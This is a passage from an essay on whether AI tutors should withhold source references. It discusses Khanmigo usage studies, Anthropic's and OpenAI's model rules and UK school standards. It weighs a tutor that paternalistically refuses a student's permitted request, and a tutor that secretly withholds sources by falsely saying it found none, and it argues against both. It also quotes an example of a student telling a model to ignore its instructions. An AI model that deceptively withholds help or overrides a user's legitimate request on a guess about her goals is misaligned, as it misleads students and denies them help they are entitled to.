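If the tutor has no calendar, it can ask the phone-ban student whether the articles are for an essay or a search exercise. She could lie, but answering takes her a few seconds, and the tutor probably learns more from her answer than from her age or account type.

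### Whether students use the tutor

A tutor can follow every instruction and still teach very little if students ignore it. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, predicted that its AI tutor, Khanmigo, would transform education. In 2026 he acknowledged that for many students it had been "a non-event" and that they didn't use it much (Miami Herald, *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*). He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to ask for help, which most won't do.

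In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions, while the others had their usual lessons. Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but earlier research would predict about the same gain from Khan Academy's exercises without an AI tutor.

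In the second year, 96% of the students sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical student used it on only a third of the days they practised. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested questions, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The education news site Chalkbeat (2026) reported that some students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer.

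Khan Academy reports in *Learning in the Open* that only about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, far below the 96% in Tennessee. The Tennessee students had daily sessions set aside for the software and needed to send only one message to be counted. Khan Academy doesn't define "engage", so the two figures probably measure different things. LA School Report also describes low use of another AI tutoring programme. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions, but used it for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

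In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan says his remark was about the first version and that AI tutoring hasn't failed. Khanmigo now asks students to explain their answers without waiting for them to ask a question. Making the tutor more visible may not be enough to increase its use. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside the exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much students used it. The fuller redesign came after their trial.

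In another experiment in the same school district, the AI tutor appeared without being asked, and students could move on only after they answered correctly. They worked more slowly but made fewer mistakes. A week later, without the AI, they did better than a comparison group, although Oreopoulos and Low describe the effect as small and imprecise.

All of these students were doing exercises, mostly in mathematics. The phone-ban student may well use a tutor more than they did because she needs it to find articles. She has less reason to ask whether an article supports her claim, so the tutor would do better to put that question beside each reference. Students ignored a tutor that opened automatically, so her lecturer might also have to ask for a sentence on what each study measured and give marks for it.

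## Whether help with sources should depend on the setting, and who decides

Lecturers set assignments, so they clearly may give a student marks for writing a sentence on what each study measured. It is less clear who may decide that an AI model should withhold five references from the same student. She asked for them, her university may be paying for the tool, and the company that built the model wrote its underlying rules.

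### Three ideas of helpfulness

When people call a model helpful, they may mean that it does what the user asked, that it serves her longer-term aims, or that it follows the instructions of the institution that provides it. For most requests, the same reply does all three, but requests for sources are fairly often an exception.

| Situation | What she asked for | What serves her longer-term aims | What the university's instructions require |
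|---|---|---|---|
| The essay is due tomorrow, and the university has set the tool to make first-years search before it helps | Five references | Probably five references tonight, and practice another day | A search first |
| She has a library-skills exercise and finds it dull | Five references | A search | A search |
| She hopes to become a researcher, and the university has set the tool to produce finished lists | Five references | Practice in searching | Five references |

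A model that only satisfies requests will tend to please people, but their approval is a poor guide to whether it helped them. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might undermine people's own judgement. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to do so. The study concerned distorted beliefs, values and actions, not references, so it is mainly a warning against judging a tutor by how much students like it.

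To serve a student's longer-term aims, the model has to guess what they are. A student who said in September that she wanted to get better at research was not asking for a lesson late one night in November. She has other long-term aims too, such as passing the course and keeping her job.

The university knows more about the course than the model does, but its reasons can differ from the student's. If it is worried about misconduct cases, it might tell the model to withhold every reference, even from students whose lecturers are happy for them to start from an AI-generated list.

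### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it wants from its model, Claude, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

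Under that rule, the phone-ban student gets her five references if she asks for them, and guidance if she has said she wants to learn to search. Deciding what Claude may "reasonably infer" is harder. Perhaps a pasted assignment sheet headed "library skills" is enough to infer that she wants to learn, and being a first-year is not, but Anthropic leaves this to Claude's judgement.

Under the honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a company or university that builds a tool on Claude can restrict what it helps with, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so they can look elsewhere. Claude also shouldn't give a deliberately weaker answer while pretending to do its best. A university could therefore have Claude withhold references, but not have it pretend it found none. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to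 the constitution.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. The company's own firm rules come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's requests. One example closely resembles a tutor that withholds sources. A developer has told the model to tutor a ninth-grader in mathematics and to give hints instead of the solution, but the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI says the model should keep guiding the student one step at a time.

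The same ranking would let a lecturer set up a custom chatbot inside ChatGPT that withholds references, because whoever builds one can count as its developer. OpenAI gives developers so much freedom because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That is a weak safeguard for students, who don't choose their university's tool and won't change university because a chatbot annoys them. They can open a rival chatbot in another tab, but then the restriction has achieved nothing.

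On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and "human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both sides of the argument about tutors could claim that value, because five references let the student act tonight, while an hour of practice at finding sources would let her act without the model next year.

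Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a more useful passage from the new text, which warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model may raise something the user could later regret overlooking, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made. This suggests that a model helping the phone-ban student should mention that she may want to search first if the assignment tests searching, then give her the references if she still wants them.

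Mowshowitz finds the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, so a developer's rule against giving answers presumably still outranks the student's request. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A bare request for five articles is a difficult case. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow them.

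OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. They focus on dangers such as self-harm and romantic roleplay, and don't settle whether a fourteen-year-old should get a finished reference list. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list two additions from August 2026: guidance on false or unsupported premises, and a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both matter for references and apply to adults as well as teenagers.

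### What governments expect of tools for schools

The clearest published rule that help should vary with the setting is in the UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which sets product safety standards for suppliers to schools and colleges in England. By default, the Department expects products not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. They should start with hints, ask the learner to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.

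The Department treats research and writing tools differently. It says they help with choosing topics, summarising research papers and citing properly, and accepts that they may give full solutions more readily. It expects some friction, or a teacher's approval, before a learner can switch from a coaching mode to one of these tools. Its list of tools covered by the rules on answers includes personal tutors but not research aids. It says the list is incomplete, but the omission looks deliberate because it names research aids in its rules on filtering and mental health.

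Neither description mentions finding sources. If a fourteen-year-old is doing an exercise on searching, five references are the final answer, and a tutor that gave them immediately would seem to break the standard. If she is writing an essay, the references are closer to raw material, and the same school product might supply them in its research mode, after the extra step. The standards don't cover universities, so they don't apply to the undergraduate in the phone-ban example.

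The Department's rules on manipulation are simpler to apply. Products shouldn't deceive users or show unjustified confidence, so they shouldn't pretend that no articles exist or present a guessed reference as certain. They also shouldn't threaten to withhold benefits if a user fails to complete some action. The Department can hardly have meant this to stop a tutor from saying "no references until you have searched", though a literal reading could, because it also asks for an attempt before a full solution.

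The updated standards set out what the government expects, but they can't by themselves stop a supplier from ignoring them. The education secretary therefore overstated their effect in saying, in a speech published by the Department for Education, that they prevent AI "acting as a substitute for cognitive development". Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools already in schools fall short of the standards. The Department is still working out what they mean in practice. In the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, researchers working with the Department ask people to send in imagined examples, and one about a pupil who wants five articles would be useful.

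UNESCO's 2023 *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* also advises against using generative AI where it would deprive learners of chances to develop their abilities, for example through independent reasoning. Someone still has to decide whether spending an hour searching a database for sources is one of those chances.

### Testing the case for a separate tutor norm

The argument that a tutor should treat a request for sources differently from an assistant depends on four premises:

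1. Learners have a standing goal of learning, which persists even when they ask for something else.
2. The system can recognise when that goal applies to a request.
3. A different response serves the goal better than a finished list does.
4. Someone has the authority to impose that response.

Enrolling on a course is decent evidence that a student wants to learn something, but weaker evidence that she wants to learn any particular skill. The phone-ban student may care a great deal about schools and not at all about databases, as is true of plenty of good teachers. Supporters of a tutor norm can answer that her course requires the skill whether she cares about it or not. But then the goal is the course's rather than hers, and the argument relies much more on authority.

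Recognising the goal is hard unless the tutor has the assignment or asks about it.

The evidence that a different response would serve the student better comes almost entirely from other tasks, and it supports withholding references mainly in a search exercise. A norm for tutors should also need stronger evidence the more of her time it could waste. If the tutor gives her the references and adds a useless question about what each study measured, she loses a minute. If it refuses to give her the references, she could lose an evening, so refusing needs better evidence.

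Who decides depends on the task. A lecturer can say what counts as the student's own work in a graded exercise, but not what the student reads about phone bans for the student newspaper. The company that made the model can decide which product to offer, but it hasn't seen the course.

Suppose a company is 80% sure of each of the four premises for a typical request, and the premises are independent. It should then be only about 41% sure that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). When a lecturer sets a search exercise and configures the tutor for it, the exercise supplies the goal, the configuration determines when that goal applies, and the lecturer has authority over the exercise. The only remaining doubt is whether withholding works, so the lecturer can be about 80% sure. These figures are invented, but the gap between the company and the lecturer doesn't depend on them much.

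### Four positions

Supporters of a single norm think that the same request should get the same answer, whoever makes it. Students and journalists then both know what to expect. Nobody has to prove that they are not a student, and the company doesn't have to collect ages or timetables. Anyone who wants coaching can ask for it.

The search exercise poses a problem for this view, but supporters reply that a lecturer can run it in a library session and ban chatbots, as mathematics teachers do with calculators. That works for an hour of assessment, but giving students regular practice this way would take a lot of staff time, and most of the searching they need to learn happens at home.

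The school could set the norm for tutors. A lecturer knows when the course is meant to teach searching, a lecturer's rule covers everyone on the course, and students can complain about it to someone who can change it. This argument is much better for lecturers than for universities as a whole, because an administrator who writes one rule for 20,000 students knows hardly more than the company about what any of them is working on. A busy lecturer may also forget to turn the rule off after week five, so it should expire automatically.

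**A rule the student chooses.** In September, the student might ask the tutor to make her search for sources before it supplies any, because she expects to be tempted to skip the search in November. People trying to quit smoking do something similar when they give a friend their cigarettes. She is limiting her own choice for a reason she accepts, so it is hard to call the tutor's later reluctance disrespectful. She could also ask for a ten-minute wait before the setting turns off.

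The students who choose this setting are probably not the ones who most need it. A university could turn it on by default and let students turn it off, but then the university would largely be making the choice for them.

**Higher standards of checking for everyone.** On this view, the dispute about tutors distracts from the main problem, which is that models give people bad sources. A company that makes its model open the articles it cites and label the references it recalled from memory helps every user, without having to know who they are. The only good reason to oppose this is the cost. But it gives students no practice in searching, so anyone who wants them to learn that skill has to adopt one of the other positions as well.

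The school and the student disagree only when the student wants references that her lecturer doesn't want her to have yet. Most objections to a tutor norm are about that case.

### Paternalism and adult students

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. A tutor is being paternalistic when it withholds the answer to a nineteen-year-old's clear question because it would be better for her to search for it herself.

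Universities can reply that the student agreed to be taught when she enrolled, and that teaching involves tasks she wouldn't have picked. They can also reply that other people rely on her marks. If an employer takes a good mark in research methods to mean that she can find evidence, the rule protects the employer as well as her, and is no more paternalistic than a closed-book exam.

A critic might agree that both replies succeed for assessed work but think that neither applies beyond it. The student also uses her university account to look up phone addiction because she is worried about her brother, and she never agreed to have that treated as an exercise. A university that wants a teacher's authority should therefore apply the rule only to the assignments it sets.

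Supporters of tutor norms also point out that no default is neutral. A model that always gives a finished list steers students away from searching, just as a tutor steers them towards it. But students can undo some defaults more easily than others. A tutor that suggests a search but lets the student decline in one click influences her choice, while one that refuses to give her the list makes the choice for her.

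The objection is weaker for the fourteen-year-old, because schools choose tasks for pupils all day and parents expect them to. Pupils may even agree with the limits. Davies reports that many of the Department for Education's changes reflect discussions with students, and calls this a powerful mandate. But a pupil who took no part in those discussions may still disagree with the policy.

### Unequal access and misclassified users

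If only the university's tutor withholds references, students can still get them by paying for another model, and a student whose mother is a professor of education can ask her. The rule then mainly restricts students who have no alternative and those honest enough not to look for one.

A lecturer can reduce the unfairness by attaching the rule to the assignment, so that no student may use a ready-made list in a search exercise, wherever the list comes from. The rule is then the same for everyone, but it is hard to enforce at home, and honest students lose out if others ignore it. Asking students to hand in their search terms and explain why they rejected two articles would help, because a finished list doesn't contain that information. A model could invent it, but inventing a believable search takes some knowledge of searching. For the essay, the simplest way to be fair is to let everyone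 have the references.

Software that tries to identify students with a search exercise can also mistake other people for learners. At the invented rates used earlier, it correctly sends 80 students to practise searching, but it also sends 135 people who should have been given their references. If each of those 135 people loses ten minutes, they lose 1,350 minutes in total. To make up for that, each of the 80 students would have to gain learning worth about 17 minutes.

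If the exercise had a skip button that took fifteen seconds to find and press, the 135 students would lose about 34 minutes in total. Some of the 80 would press it too. If half of them did, they would lose another 10 minutes, and the remaining 40 would need to gain only a little over a minute each to make up for the lost time. Even if half the intended students skip the practice, the button makes the rule much easier to justify because a wrong guess wastes far less time.

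If the lecturer has configured a search exercise, the tutor doesn't have to guess, so the exercise doesn't need the button. Students must be able to contact the lecturer if something goes wrong.

### What may vary and what may not

Almost everything about when an AI helps with sources, and how much, can reasonably differ between a search exercise and an essay, or between a first-year and a doctoral student.

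In any setting, a model arguably shouldn't invent references or deny having found articles that it did find, and it should tell the user when it is withholding help. These rules protect a student's ability to decide what to do next. If the tutor tells her it is withholding five articles, she can search for them herself, complain, or go to the library desk, whereas she may change her topic if it tells her that it found nothing.

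The ban on invented references has an apparent exception. A lecturer might want the tutor to plant two false references in a list of ten for students to find. This would be a good exercise, and it is acceptable if the students know beforehand that some of the references are false, though they don't need to know which. Nobody should be able to mistake the list for a real bibliography later.

Teachers often pretend not to know an answer, and they can do so without deceiving anyone. A lecturer who has taught a study for ten years might ask, "I wonder what happened to the marks after the ban?" Her students know that she knows, and an AI tutor can ask the same question. But if the tutor falsely says that it searched and found no studies, it deceives the student, who has every reason to take that as a fact about the research.

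Hidden withholding may prompt a student to search for sources herself the first time, but it makes the tutor's later reports unreliable. A student who hears that her tutor has five articles and won't share them may leave at once, whereas one who thinks there is nothing to share might start searching. But suppose the tutor really finds nothing on 5% of topics and pretends to find nothing on half of the rest. It will then report finding nothing on 52.5% of topics, and fewer than one in ten of those reports will be true (5 ÷ 52.5). Students who learn this can no longer use the tutor to discover that a question is unstudied, which is one of the more valuable things it could tell them when they are working on a dissertation.

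A tutor would avoid the deception by following Anthropic's rule that Claude should say what it can't help with, "even if not why". It wouldn't have to show its instructions. The reason is usually worth giving anyway, because a student who is told "Your lecturer wants you to search first this week" knows whom to ask if she thinks that is a mistake.

### Three students who test the line

At ten at night, a student asks the tutor for five references for her phone-ban essay, which is due at nine the next morning. The tutor suggests a quick search, she declines, and it gives her the references and says which ones it has opened. The night before a deadline is a poor time to learn about databases, and the tutor can offer the practice again before the next essay. If the work due is the search exercise itself, the lecturer's rule still applies, because the five references would be the answer. The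 tutor should say so plainly, help her choose search terms, and mention that she can ask for an extension.

Secretly withholding sources would do the most harm here. She could spend two of her eleven hours looking for a different topic because she believed nobody had studied this one.

Another student on the course is blind and uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Her library's database works badly with it, so a search that takes her classmates twenty minutes takes her an hour and a half, most of it spent finding the right button. If the tutor treated her the same as her classmates, she would do much more work without getting any more practice. The tutor should run the searches she asks for and read out the results, while she chooses the terms and picks the articles, which are the skills worth learning.

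She also shouldn't have to explain her disability to a chatbot each time. The university's disability office could arrange the setting once, with her agreement. The Department for Education's standards for schools mention adjusting filters for pupils with special needs, but their only example of an exception to the rule on full answers is a review of what learners already know, so suppliers could easily overlook cases like hers.

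A student who uses a screen reader also has to be able to hear any notice the tutor gives about its sources. If the tutor marks references it recalled from memory with a small grey icon and the screen reader skips the icon, she gets the reference without the warning that it may be wrong.

A school teacher logs in with a student account to see what her class will see, and asks for five articles on phone bans for a reading list. The tutor tells her to try a search first. She replies that she is the teacher, but any pupil could type the same thing and the tutor has no way to tell them apart, so it should keep to the student setting.

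That does her very little harm if the tutor says it is withholding articles. She sees that the student setting is the reason, logs in with her own account and gets them. The Department for Education expects products to let administrators give different users different permissions, so a school product should have an account for her without the student restrictions. If the tutor had claimed to find nothing, she might have left phone bans off the class reading list. Her request could also appear in the reports that the Department wants teachers to receive on how often pupils ask AI to do their work, so the product should let her remove it.
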